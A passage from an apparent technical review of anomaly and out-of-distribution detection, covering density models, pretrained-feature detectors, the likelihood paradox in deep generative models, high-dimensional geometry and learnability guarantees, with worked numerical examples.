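Dietterich gives an example with a two-dimensional bell curve. Both measurements average about 2, with standard deviations of about 1 and 2, and they tend to rise and fall together. The surprise is 2.2 at the average and 9.6 at the point (3, −2). Neither value at that point is remarkable alone, since the first is only one standard deviation above its average and the second only two below, but high values of the first rarely occur with low values of the second.

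A single bell curve is too simple for most sensor data. A normalizing flow starts with a bell curve over a variable z and bends it into the shape of the data through a series of reversible steps, x = F(z). To score an observation, the model runs the steps backwards:

$$p(x) = \mathcal{N}\big(F^{-1}(x);\,0,\,I\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial F^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. If F doubles a one-dimensional z, then x = 2 corresponds to z = 1, where the bell curve has a height of 0.242. Doubling spreads the same probability over twice the length, so p(2) is half of that, 0.121, and the score is 2.1.

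Density models assume that anomalies are improbable, but the CMS Collaboration notes that normalizing flows can give outliers a high probability. Dietterich concludes that a density over raw pixels is the wrong quantity, and that detectors should first learn a representation in which images with similar content lie close together. The important human choice is then the representation, though designers also choose the type of model and, for simpler density estimates, the width of the smoothing around each training point.

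### Invented tasks and pretrained networks

Self-supervised detectors train on labels that a program generates from the nominal data. In one version, the program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network learns to identify the rotation. If T_r(x) is the image turned by r, the score is

$$A(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\log p\big(r \mid T_r(x)\big)$$

If the network gives the correct rotation a probability of 0.95 each time, the score is 0.05. For an unfamiliar object it may give only 0.5, which raises the score to 0.69. The assumption is that the network needs features of the normal objects to solve the task and that these features will be missing or misleading in an anomaly. The method works for cars, which have a top and a bottom, but not for a ball bearing seen from above, because nobody can tell how far it has turned.

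Other methods train a network to recognise artificial anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues list CutPaste, DRAEM and NSA among the methods that learn from synthetic anomalies or deliberately shifted images. Such a detector may find only the anomalies its designers imagined. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* calls this a severe drawback, since the artificial anomalies have to match the unknown distribution of the real ones. Still, Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that methods built on image transformations outperform their own reconstruction score on several categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

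Augmentations, the alterations the program applies to training images, take over much of the role of hand-made features. The detector learns to ignore brightness if training treats a brighter copy of an image as the same thing, and it becomes sensitive to orientation if training treats a rotated copy as different. For a car's front camera, whether snow on the lens counts as harmless variation might depend on whether someone added simulated snow to the training images and how they labelled it.

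A pretrained network offers a way to avoid training on the nominal data altogether. PatchCore, a detector for factory inspection, passes each nominal image through a network that has already learned to classify ordinary photographs. It takes a vector from the middle layers for each small patch of the image and stores a representative selection of these vectors in a memory M. A new image has patches with vectors φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. In its basic form, the score is the distance of the strangest patch from its nearest match in the memory:

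$$A(x) = \max_j\ \min_{m \in M}\ \lVert \varphi_j(x) - m\rVert$$

The method again applies the nearest-neighbour rule, this time to a learned representation. With a grid of 28 by 28 patches, 200 nominal images yield 156,800 vectors, so the method keeps only a selection. The location of the strangest patch also shows an inspector where to look for the scratch. Later detectors use the same approach with features from DINO, a family of networks trained on large collections of unlabelled images.

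Dietterich argues that a OneWheel would still be new to a network with such broad training, but that the network should have features that separate the board from every familiar object. Whether it does depends on the pretraining data. A network trained on everyday photographs may have poor features for thermal images or radar.

Designers also choose the layer, the patch size and the number of stored patches. Patch scoring relies on anomalies looking odd close up. The traffic light on the lorry may consist entirely of familiar patches and so score low. Outdoors, the memory must cover far more normal variation than on a production line, where the camera and the lighting stay the same.

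### Choosing settings without anomalies

Nominal data alone rarely determine the best settings. For example, a larger bottleneck always allows a lower training error, but the lowest training error may not give the best detector. Klüttermann and colleagues point out that bottleneck size is hard to choose without labelled anomalies. But if developers use known anomalies to choose it, a detector meant to avoid hand-made features again depends on their knowledge of what to look for.

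For their comparisons on standard image collections, Yamaç and colleagues trained only on nominal data but followed an earlier protocol that uses a validation set containing anomalies to choose which version of the network to keep. They therefore used anomalies to decide when to stop training the detector that averaged 71.7% AUROC on CIFAR-10, against 69.6% for the best competitor. A team that deploys a detector on a road has no such validation set for hazards it has not thought of.

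The CMS Collaboration faced the same problem and chose not to use the AUROC to decide when to stop training, since that would have required the anomalies. It instead used the Wasserstein distance, which can be computed from nominal data and the random walk alone. In the tests, detection was best when this distance was at its minimum.

For ordinary autoencoders, Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for inputs that the network rebuilds well but should not. With a two-number bottleneck, a grid of codes is enough. For larger bottlenecks, they suggest starting from random codes and optimising for low error far from the nominal data. Someone then has to judge what the search finds. In the network trained on 0s and 1s, one suspicious region with few training examples turned out to contain a normal 1 written at an unusual slant.

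## Theory: distance and density in high dimensions

Detectors based on distance or probability rely on intuitions from two or three dimensions. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and distance and density behave very differently in spaces with that many dimensions.

### One faulty sensor among thousands

Suppose a plant has d sensors whose normal readings are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Take two normal observations, x and y. In each channel, the difference xᵢ − yᵢ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so its square has a mean of 2. The square of a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and variance v has a variance of 2v², which here is 8. Summing over d independent channels gives

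$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2d, \qquad \mathrm{SD}\big(\lVert x-y\rVert^2\big) = \sqrt{8d}$$

The mean grows in proportion to d, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of d, so distances between normal observations become more alike relative to their size.

Now let one sensor jump by six standard deviations. On average this adds 36 to the squared distance, however many other sensors there are.

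| Sensors | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | The jump, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 200 | 28 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 89 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 283 | 0.13 |

With 10,000 sensors, a detector that scored each observation x by its squared distance from one stored normal observation y would have an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than chance. Averaging over a very large store of normal data would raise the AUROC only to about 0.57, because it removes the randomness in y but not in x.

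Yet the fault is large. A healthy sensor strays that far from its mean about twice in a billion readings, and the most extreme of 10,000 healthy readings is typically only about four standard deviations out. A rule that checked the most extreme channel would catch the fault at once, but in the sum of squares, the ordinary noise of the other 9,999 channels hides it.

Checking channels one at a time misses anomalies that are visible only in the correlations among all the attributes, as Talagala, Hyndman and Smith-Miles point out in *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019). Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 10,000 channels form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. A search through that many combinations will also find something odd in almost any normal observation.

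High dimensions make some changes easier to detect. If all 10,000 sensors shift by half a standard deviation, the squared distance rises by 2,500, which is 8.8 times its own standard deviation. With 10 sensors, the same shift adds only 2.5, or 0.28 times the standard deviation of the squared distance. Pixels are far from independent, but plain pixel distance has the same bias towards widespread changes. Light snow alters nearly every pixel, while a distant OneWheel alters a few dozen, so a detector that uses pixel distance would react more to the covariate shift than to the new object.

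### When distances remain informative

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999). If the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their mean as the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of stored points end up almost equally far from a new observation. Independent channels with the same distribution meet this condition, but many real datasets do not.

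Suppose the 10,000 sensors record only 10 independent signals, with 1,000 sensors on each. The squared distance between normal observations still has a mean of 20,000, but its standard deviation is now 8,944, so distances vary as much, relative to their mean, as they did with 10 sensors. The data have 10,000 dimensions but an intrinsic dimension of 10, the number of directions in which they actually vary. If one of the signals jumps by six standard deviations, all 1,000 of its sensors move together and the squared distance rises by 36,000, four times its standard deviation.

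However, a single sensor that departs from the other 999 still adds only 36, which is now 0.004 standard deviations, so correlation has made the broken sensor even harder to find by plain distance. A detector that uses the correlation, like the autoencoder in the three-sensor example, would find it easily. When intrinsic dimension is low, distance can therefore still reveal changes in the shared signals, but a fault that breaks the correlation requires a different score.

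*A Survey on Unsupervised Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Numerical Data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) argues that the signal-to-noise ratio matters more than the number of dimensions. Adding attributes makes anomalies easier to detect if the attributes help separate them from normal data, and harder if they add only noise. Distances can also keep their contrast when the data form well-separated clusters, because points in the same cluster stay much closer to each other than to points in other clusters.

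### Density and probability mass

Density has a different problem in high dimensions. For d independent standard normal coordinates, the log density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is highest at the all-zero input. A typical sample has a squared length of about d, so its log density is about d/2 below the peak. For d = 3,072, the gap is 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the density at zero is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that at a typical sample.

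Samples nevertheless lie far from zero. Their lengths cluster around √3,072, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so nearly all of them lie in a thin shell. The chance that a sample falls within half the typical distance from zero is less than 1 in 10⁴²⁴.

Probability mass is density multiplied by volume. Moving outward from half the typical length to the full length reduces the density by a factor of about 10⁵⁰⁰, but the surface area of the sphere grows by a factor of 2³⁰⁷¹, or about 10⁹²⁴, which more than makes up for the loss.

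A detector that uses −log p(x) as its anomaly score would give the all-zero input the lowest score. If the inputs are pixel values with their averages subtracted, the all-zero input is a featureless image, like one a failing camera might produce.

### House numbers that score as normal

Deep generative models make similar errors on real images. These networks, such as normalizing flows, learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Many can also compute the density of a given input, called its likelihood. Training raises the likelihood of the training images, so one would expect unfamiliar images to have lower likelihood.

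Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, and *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) calls their work a landmark study. Models trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to the photographs of house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. The same happened with models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. In each pair, the simpler dataset received higher likelihoods whichever one the models were trained on. Constant images also received very high likelihoods.

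*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports how badly this affects detection. When a flow was trained on CIFAR-10, its likelihoods separated CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.063, far worse than chance. A diffusion model scored 0.064. A flow trained on house numbers, however, detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.987.

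None of the models trained on CIFAR-10 generated a house number, yet the flow gave house numbers higher likelihoods than its own samples, with an AUROC of 0.014. Any explanation therefore has to cover both the high likelihoods and the absence of house numbers from the model's output.

### Competing explanations

**Input complexity.** Serrà and colleagues linked high likelihood to simple images. To correct for this, they compare the model with an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. A likelihood can be converted into the number of bits the model would need to store the image, and the anomaly score is that number minus the number of bits the compressor needs. Suppose the model needs 9,000 bits for a typical training image and 6,000 for an image of a house number, while the compressor needs 11,000 and 6,500. By likelihood alone, the house number looks more normal. The anomaly scores are −2,000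 and −500, so the house number now looks less normal. The method needs no examples of anomalies, but it uses outside knowledge of images through the compressor.

**Entropy.** Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derive a similar conclusion from an identity. If test data come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

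The first term measures how poorly the model fits Q, and is zero for a perfect fit. The second is the entropy of Q, or how varied its data are. If the model perfectly fits a training distribution with an entropy of 5, the average log-likelihood of that distribution's data is −5. Less varied data with a misfit of 2 and an entropy of 1 average −3, so they look more normal even though the model fits them worse.

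An average alone doesn't show that most images will be ranked wrongly, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the variation. For example, if the gap between the averages is four times the standard deviation of the difference in score between two randomly chosen images, one from each dataset, the simpler image scores higher in at least 94% of pairs.

They also show why it can help to compare the model with a reference model. Subtracting one average log-likelihood from the other cancels H(Q) and leaves only the difference in fit. Ren and colleagues trained their reference model on randomly altered copies of the normal images, and Schirrmeister and colleagues used a model trained on 80 million small images.

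Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge a gap in the entropy argument. If the two datasets share no images and the model is perfect, the misfit is infinite and house numbers should have zero likelihood. Real models don't behave this way, so poor fit may be part of the problem. The paper reports no experiments that separate the two terms, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

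Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to the inductive bias of normalizing flows. When trained on raw pixels, the usual designs mainly learn local correlations, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which also occur in images of unfamiliar things. One remedy is to train the flow on a learned representation instead. But diffusion models fail on the same dataset pairs without having a flow's architecture, so a complete explanation must cover more than flows.

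Generative models usually start from a bell curve, which has a single peak, while real data often form clusters. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained a small flow on two separate clusters in a plane and tested it on points between them. The average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the clusters and −4.87 for the points between them, so the flow hardly distinguished the two groups. When the starting distribution had two peaks, the average for the points between the clusters fell to −40.11.

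The same change lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits under models trained on the trouser and sneaker images from Fashion-MNIST. But models with a single peak still gave the digits high likelihoods when trained on only trousers or only sneakers, so multiple clusters cannot be the whole cause. Kamoi and Kobayashi also used small subsets of the data, because the full datasets would have needed many clusters.

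Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that the models simply estimate the training distribution badly. Kamkari and colleagues object that the likelihoods also fail to distinguish house numbers from images the model itself generated. Those images come from the model's own distribution, so a poor fit to the training data cannot explain this failure.

### Likelihood and local intrinsic dimension

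Kamkari and colleagues propose that unfamiliar images lie in regions with high density but so little volume that they contain very little probability mass. This can happen when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images, meaning that they vary in fewer directions. The local intrinsic dimension at x is the number of directions in which data can vary near x. It is 1 on a thread and 2 on a sheet, even if both are in three-dimensional space.

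Their main example can be given numbers. A model in three dimensions draws 99.9% of its samples from a sheet and 0.1% from a thread some distance away. The sheet has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The thread has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. At its centre, the thread's density is about ten times the sheet's, although the model draws from the thread only once in a thousand samples. If σ is the large standard deviation and ε the small one, the effective volume around the centre of either shape is proportional to

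$$\varepsilon^3\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}}$$

where LID is the local intrinsic dimension. The sheet's volume is therefore 10,000 times the thread's.

This also explains why models give high density to unfamiliar images that are simpler than the training images, but not to more complex ones. A model could give house numbers a high density without ever generating one, because they would occupy a low-dimensional region with negligible volume. More complex images would occupy a large volume, so a model that gave them high density would generate them.

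The argument doesn't explain why images of house numbers fall in the high-density regions. For that, Kamkari and colleagues use the existing explanation based on local pixel correlations, which they regard as complementary to their own.

To turn the explanation into a detector, they have to estimate the dimension at an input for which they have no neighbouring data. They get it from the trained model:

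- In a flow, a small step in the starting variable z moves the output x. The matrix of derivatives gives the amount of stretching in each direction. Directions with almost no stretching don't count, so the estimate is the number of stretching factors above a cut-off τ.
- A diffusion model learns how to change a noisy image to remove the noise. Close to the region where the model concentrates its probability, these corrections point straight back to the region. Kamkari and colleagues add slight noise to x many times and count the independent directions among the corrections, again with a cut-off. Subtracting this count from the total number of dimensions leaves the intrinsic dimension.

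Performance depends heavily on τ. Kamkari and colleagues adjust it until the model's estimates for 80 training images match the average from a standard method based on neighbouring training data. This gave the flow an AUROC of 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, compared with about 0.73 for two fixed values of τ.

The final rule accepts an input as normal only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension both exceed their thresholds. Kamkari and colleagues compared this rule with several other fixes, using the same trained flow to re-run the flow-based ones. They also compared it with the normalized autoencoder, which learns to avoid reconstructing unfamiliar inputs.

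| AUROC | Fashion-MNIST, tested on MNIST | CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | CIFAR-10, tested on celebrity faces | House numbers, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Compressor correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Ratio to a background model | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
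| Normalized autoencoder | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.948 |

The compressor correction and the background model both lose accuracy in the last column, where plain likelihood was already nearly perfect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, criticize many repairs for the same fault and propose that a new score should at least match plain likelihood on every pair. They know of the geometric explanation but still describe the ultimate cause of the paradox as unresolved.

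Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUROC in a way that almost guarantees that combining the two thresholds will appear to meet that standard. At each false-alarm rate, they use labelled anomalies in the test data to pick the best of about half a million pairs of thresholds. Some pairs set the dimension threshold so low that it rejects nothing, which leaves only the likelihood threshold, so the AUROC can hardly fall below that of likelihood alone. An engineer who has to set both thresholds without examples of anomalies has no such guarantee.

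The remedy also does little to detect new categories whose images look as complex as the training images. CIFAR-100 contains classes that CIFAR-10 lacks, but its photographs are similar. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.521 by likelihood and 0.562 with both thresholds. This weakness is consistent with the theory, which gives no way to separate new images that vary in as many directions as the training images. Detecting a OneWheel rider in traffic is probably more like this case than like detecting a house number among photographs of animals.

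### What a perfect density leaves out

Le Lan and Dinh argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even if a model learned the nominal density exactly, its ranking of anomalies would depend on how someone chose to represent the data.

For example, a sensor measures distances r between 1 and 100 metres, and short distances are more common, with p(r) = 1/(r ln 100). A second system records the same measurements as u = 1/r, a quantity that stereo cameras use. The density needs the same correction for stretching as in a normalizing flow:

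$$p(u) = p(r)\left|\frac{dr}{du}\right| = p(r)\,r^2 = \frac{r}{\ln 100}$$

In metres, a reading of 5 has a density of 0.043 and a reading of 50 has a density of 0.0043, so the longer distance looks more anomalous. In the second system, the same two readings have densities of 1.1 and 10.9, so the shorter distance looks more anomalous. Both sets of densities are correct, and the measurements contain the same information in both systems.

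Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a detector should estimate the probability that x came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

where p(x) is the nominal density. A change of coordinates multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If anomalies are spread evenly between 1 and 100 metres, the ratio is 0.23 at 5 metres and 2.3 at 50 metres in either system.

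The ratio requires a distribution of anomalies, which nobody has for an open world. But ranking by p(x) alone also implies one, because it gives the same order as the ratio would if anomalies were spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. In the example, changing from metres to 1/r changes the implied distribution.

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a density model that fits the nominal data worse is better at detecting OOD data. Nominal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow the same curve with mean 2. The model is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean μ. Setting μ = 0 reproduces the nominal density exactly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model's fit to the nominal data gets worse, but the AUROC rises towards its maximum of 0.921. Nearly all of the gain occurs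 by μ = −3.

The correct density raises the score in both tails, although all the useful evidence of an anomaly lies on the right. A distorted model with a very low mean gives higher scores to larger values, but this works only because we know where the anomalies are. If the anomalies' mean were −2 instead, the distorted model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the correct density would still reach 0.855. A better density is therefore not necessarily a better detector, but that is no reason to prefer a bad density when the anomalies are unknown.

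Li and colleagues found the same mismatch in trained networks. They fitted a bell curve to each class in the features a network computes for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As they gradually replaced the measured spread and correlation of the features with equal spread in every direction and no correlation, the fit to nominal data worsened, but detection of images from classes outside the training set steadily improved. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, the worst-fitting models detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but past a certain point a better fit reduced the AUROC.

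Another test used a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with its error in removing noise as the anomaly score. The model detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. It could often restore noisy textures accurately even though it had not been trained on that collection, much as an autoencoder can rebuild an anomaly.

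Li and colleagues argue that density-based detectors can fail because densities capture distinctions irrelevant to the detector's purpose. Suppose the nominal data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, divided evenly into 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that captures breeds will give nearly every dog a higher anomaly score than any cat. If the aim is to find other species, the detector needs a coarser representation that records only "cat" or "dog". But the right representation depends on which differences the user cares about, and nominal data alone don't contain that information.

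### Typicality tests and their limits

Nalisnick and colleagues responded to the paradox with a test for typicality. Instead of asking whether an input's likelihood is high, the test asks whether it is close to the likelihoods of normal data. A simple version of the score is

$$A(x) = \left|\log p(x) + H\right|$$

where H is the entropy of the nominal distribution, which one can estimate as the average of −log p over normal data. In the 3,072-dimensional bell curve, the log densities of normal samples have a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The all-zero input is 1,536 nats too high, or 39 standard deviations from normal, so the test rejects it easily.

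An input in which every coordinate is 1, such as an image one standard deviation too bright at every pixel, has a length of exactly √3,072 and an exactly typical likelihood, so the test gives it a score of 0. Yet the average of its coordinates is 1, while that of a normal sample stays within a few hundredths of 0. By that average, the all-ones input is 55 standard deviations from normal and the all-zero input is perfectly typical.

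Li and colleagues use this contrast between length and average to argue that typicality depends on a subjective choice of what to measure. Even the log-likelihood, which may seem the natural choice, changes with the coordinates, so a typicality test that uses it also depends on them.

Real anomalies can also have typical likelihoods. In Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition, normal data with no misfit and an entropy of 5 have the same average log-likelihood as OOD data with a misfit of 3 and an entropy of 2. The typicality test uses the entropy of the normal data but not that of the incoming data, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

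Other typicality tests compare the correlations between a network's features, or fit a second density to several statistics at once. Using several statistics can catch anomalies that a single one misses. For example, the length and the average together would catch both the all-zero and the all-ones input. But people still have to choose the statistics.

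## Theory: what can be guaranteed about unseen inputs

Each score described so far fails on some kind of input, and a better score may only fail on a different kind. Learning theorists study whether any algorithm trained only on nominal data can have a guarantee about inputs unlike those data. The answer depends on the assumptions made about the unseen inputs and on whether the guarantee covers missed anomalies or only false alarms.

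### When OOD detection is learnable

Ordinary classification has guarantees of this kind. A problem is learnable in the probably-approximately-correct (PAC) sense if some algorithm, given enough examples, finds with high probability a rule whose error is close to the lowest that any permitted rule could achieve. The number of examples needed does not depend on the data's distribution, but the test data must come from the same distribution as the training data.

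Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the definition to test data that contain an unknown fraction α of OOD inputs. The risk of a rule h is then

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

In the simplest case, R_in is the share of nominal inputs the rule rejects and R_out is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. A domain is a nominal distribution paired with an OOD distribution. OOD detection is learnable over a set of domains if a single algorithm, trained only on nominal examples, approaches the lowest possible risk for every domain in the set and every α as the number of examples grows.

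Overlap between the nominal and OOD distributions makes this impossible. Suppose nominal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD readings between 1 and 3. A rule that accepts readings between 1 and 2 misses half of the OOD inputs, and a rule that rejects them raises a false alarm on half of the nominal inputs. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting these readings gives a risk of 0.05 and rejecting them gives 0.45. If 90% are OOD, the two risks swap. Nominal data contain no information about α, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both cases.

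Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable problem must meet:

$$\min_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \min_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

In the example, the right side is 0 because accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero. The left side is 0.05 when α is 0.1, so the condition fails. The set of all possible domains includes cases like this one, so OOD detection is not learnable over it with any non-trivial set of rules.

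AUROC does not depend on α, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, the best ranking for OOD data with a mean of 2 is the worst for OOD data with a mean of −2, and it is impossible to tell from nominal data alone which case applies.

Even if nominal and OOD data never overlap, the guarantees can still fail because the best rule can still depend on α. Suppose each permitted rule accepts a single interval of readings. Half of the nominal readings are 1, half are 3, and every OOD reading is 2. No interval accepts 1 and 3 but rejects 2. If α is below a third, the best rule accepts all three values. If α is above a third, the best rule accepts only 1 or only 3.

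Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, which means they can split two points in every possible way but cannot do so for any three. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally ensures learnability. Fang and colleagues prove that for non-overlapping data, a finite VC dimension rules out learnability if each input can be rejected by at least one rule and there is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

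They also find cases in which OOD detection is learnable. For rules built from fully connected neural networks and data that don't overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, since 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each allow about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images. But with a single nominal class, the rules must then include almost every way of dividing the inputs into known and unknown, which requires an enormous model.

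A more practical result assumes a finite number of possible nominal distributions. OOD detection is then learnable if and only if, for each nominal distribution, a single rule can get arbitrarily close to the lowest error on both the nominal data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. Nobody can check this condition from nominal data alone, because it also depends on the OOD data.

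### Letting the sample size vary

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability requires one sample size, fixed in advance for a given accuracy and confidence, that is large enough for every domain. Non-uniform learnability lets the number of examples depend on the domain, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a good enough rule.

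For example, assume that every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from all possible nominal inputs. The algorithm draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and accepts any input that falls inside a ball. It never accepts an OOD input, so its only errors are false alarms. These become rarer as the balls cover more of the nominal region.

Suppose the nominal data consist of k equally common kinds of input, each forming a cluster smaller than τ and far from the others. The rule rejects a nominal input if none of the n training examples is of the same kind, which happens with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. Reducing this probability below 5% takes 29 examples for 10 kinds, 2,995 for 1,000 kinds and about three million for a million kinds. No single sample size works for every k, but a team can keep collecting data until the rule accepts nearly all of a fresh nominal sample. This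 check requires no anomalies.

Garov and Chaudhuri obtain different answers under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may vary | Learnable with one sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal and OOD data do not overlap | No | No |
| They lie more than a known τ apart | Yes | If the nominal region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two densities changes only gradually, within known limits | Yes | If the nominal region has a known maximum width |
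| They do not overlap, and the nominal region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the nominal data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row is stronger than the earlier impossibility result because it allows any rule. However many examples the algorithm has seen, infinitely many domains remain consistent with them. An algorithm that guards against all these domains must also reject much of the nominal data. The proof uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. These rules have a VC dimension of only 1, so the result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough when some permitted rule makes no errors.

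The positive results are of little use for raw images. If the nominal region is a ball four times as wide as τ, each training example covers at most 1/2ᵈ of the ball's volume in d dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions and evenly spread data, covering 95% of the ball would take more than 10⁹²⁴ examples. A learned representation with few dimensions could reduce this number, but one would still need to know τ, the distance to objects that nobody has seen. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties, and because the theory considers the worst case.

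### Recovering the unknowns from a mixture

Unlabelled data from deployment offer another way around the impossibility results, because they may already contain some unknowns. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses such data to obtain a guarantee on missed detections. Its example is the survey of freshwater insects, where biologists may have a reasonable idea of how many specimens belong to unfamiliar species.

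The method needs a clean dataset, an unlabelled mixture and the fraction α of unknowns in the mixture. Let F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) be the shares of clean data, mixture and unknowns with anomaly scores of t or less. Since the mixture consists of nominal data and unknowns,

$$F_m(t) = (1-\alpha)F_0(t) + \alpha F_a(t), \qquad F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

The second equation gives the score distribution of the unknowns without anyone having to identify a single one. To catch 95% of them, the algorithm chooses the highest threshold at which F_a is no more than 5%. Suppose α is 0.1:

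| Threshold t | Clean data, F₀ | Mixture, F_m | Unknowns, F_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.980 | 0.912 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.60 |

At a threshold of 6, F_a is (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 0.05, so among 1,000 new inputs, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 unknowns and raise 90 false alarms on the 900 nominal inputs. A worse anomaly score would still meet the target, but with more false alarms.

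Dividing by α also magnifies sampling error. If the mixture has 1,000 inputs, the figure of 0.815 has a standard error of about 0.012, which becomes 0.12 in F_a, more than twice the 5% that the algorithm is looking for. Liu and colleagues prove that both datasets should contain more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

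inputs. If the algorithm aims to miss a share q of the unknowns, it will then miss at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With all three set to 0.05, the guarantee is that it catches at least 90%. This requires about 315,000 inputs in each dataset if α is 10%, and 35 million if α is 1%. For kangaroos in one frame in ten million, it would require 3.5 × 10¹⁷ frames, which the six cameras of a nuScenes car would take some 150 million years to record.

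The bound is loose. In a test on artificial data with nine dimensions and a target of 98%, the method caught 97.5% of the unknowns with 10,000 inputs in each dataset when α was 10%, and 93.2% when α was 1%. With only 100 inputs in each dataset and an α of 1%, it caught 71%.

An overestimate of α keeps the guarantee valid, as long as unknowns tend to score higher than nominal data, but it can cause many false alarms. If someone enters 11% for α in the example instead of 10%, the algorithm treats some nominal inputs as unknowns. These make up about 9% of its supposed unknowns, and many have low scores. To keep F_a at 5%, the algorithm has to lower the threshold until 45% of nominal inputs trigger an alarm.

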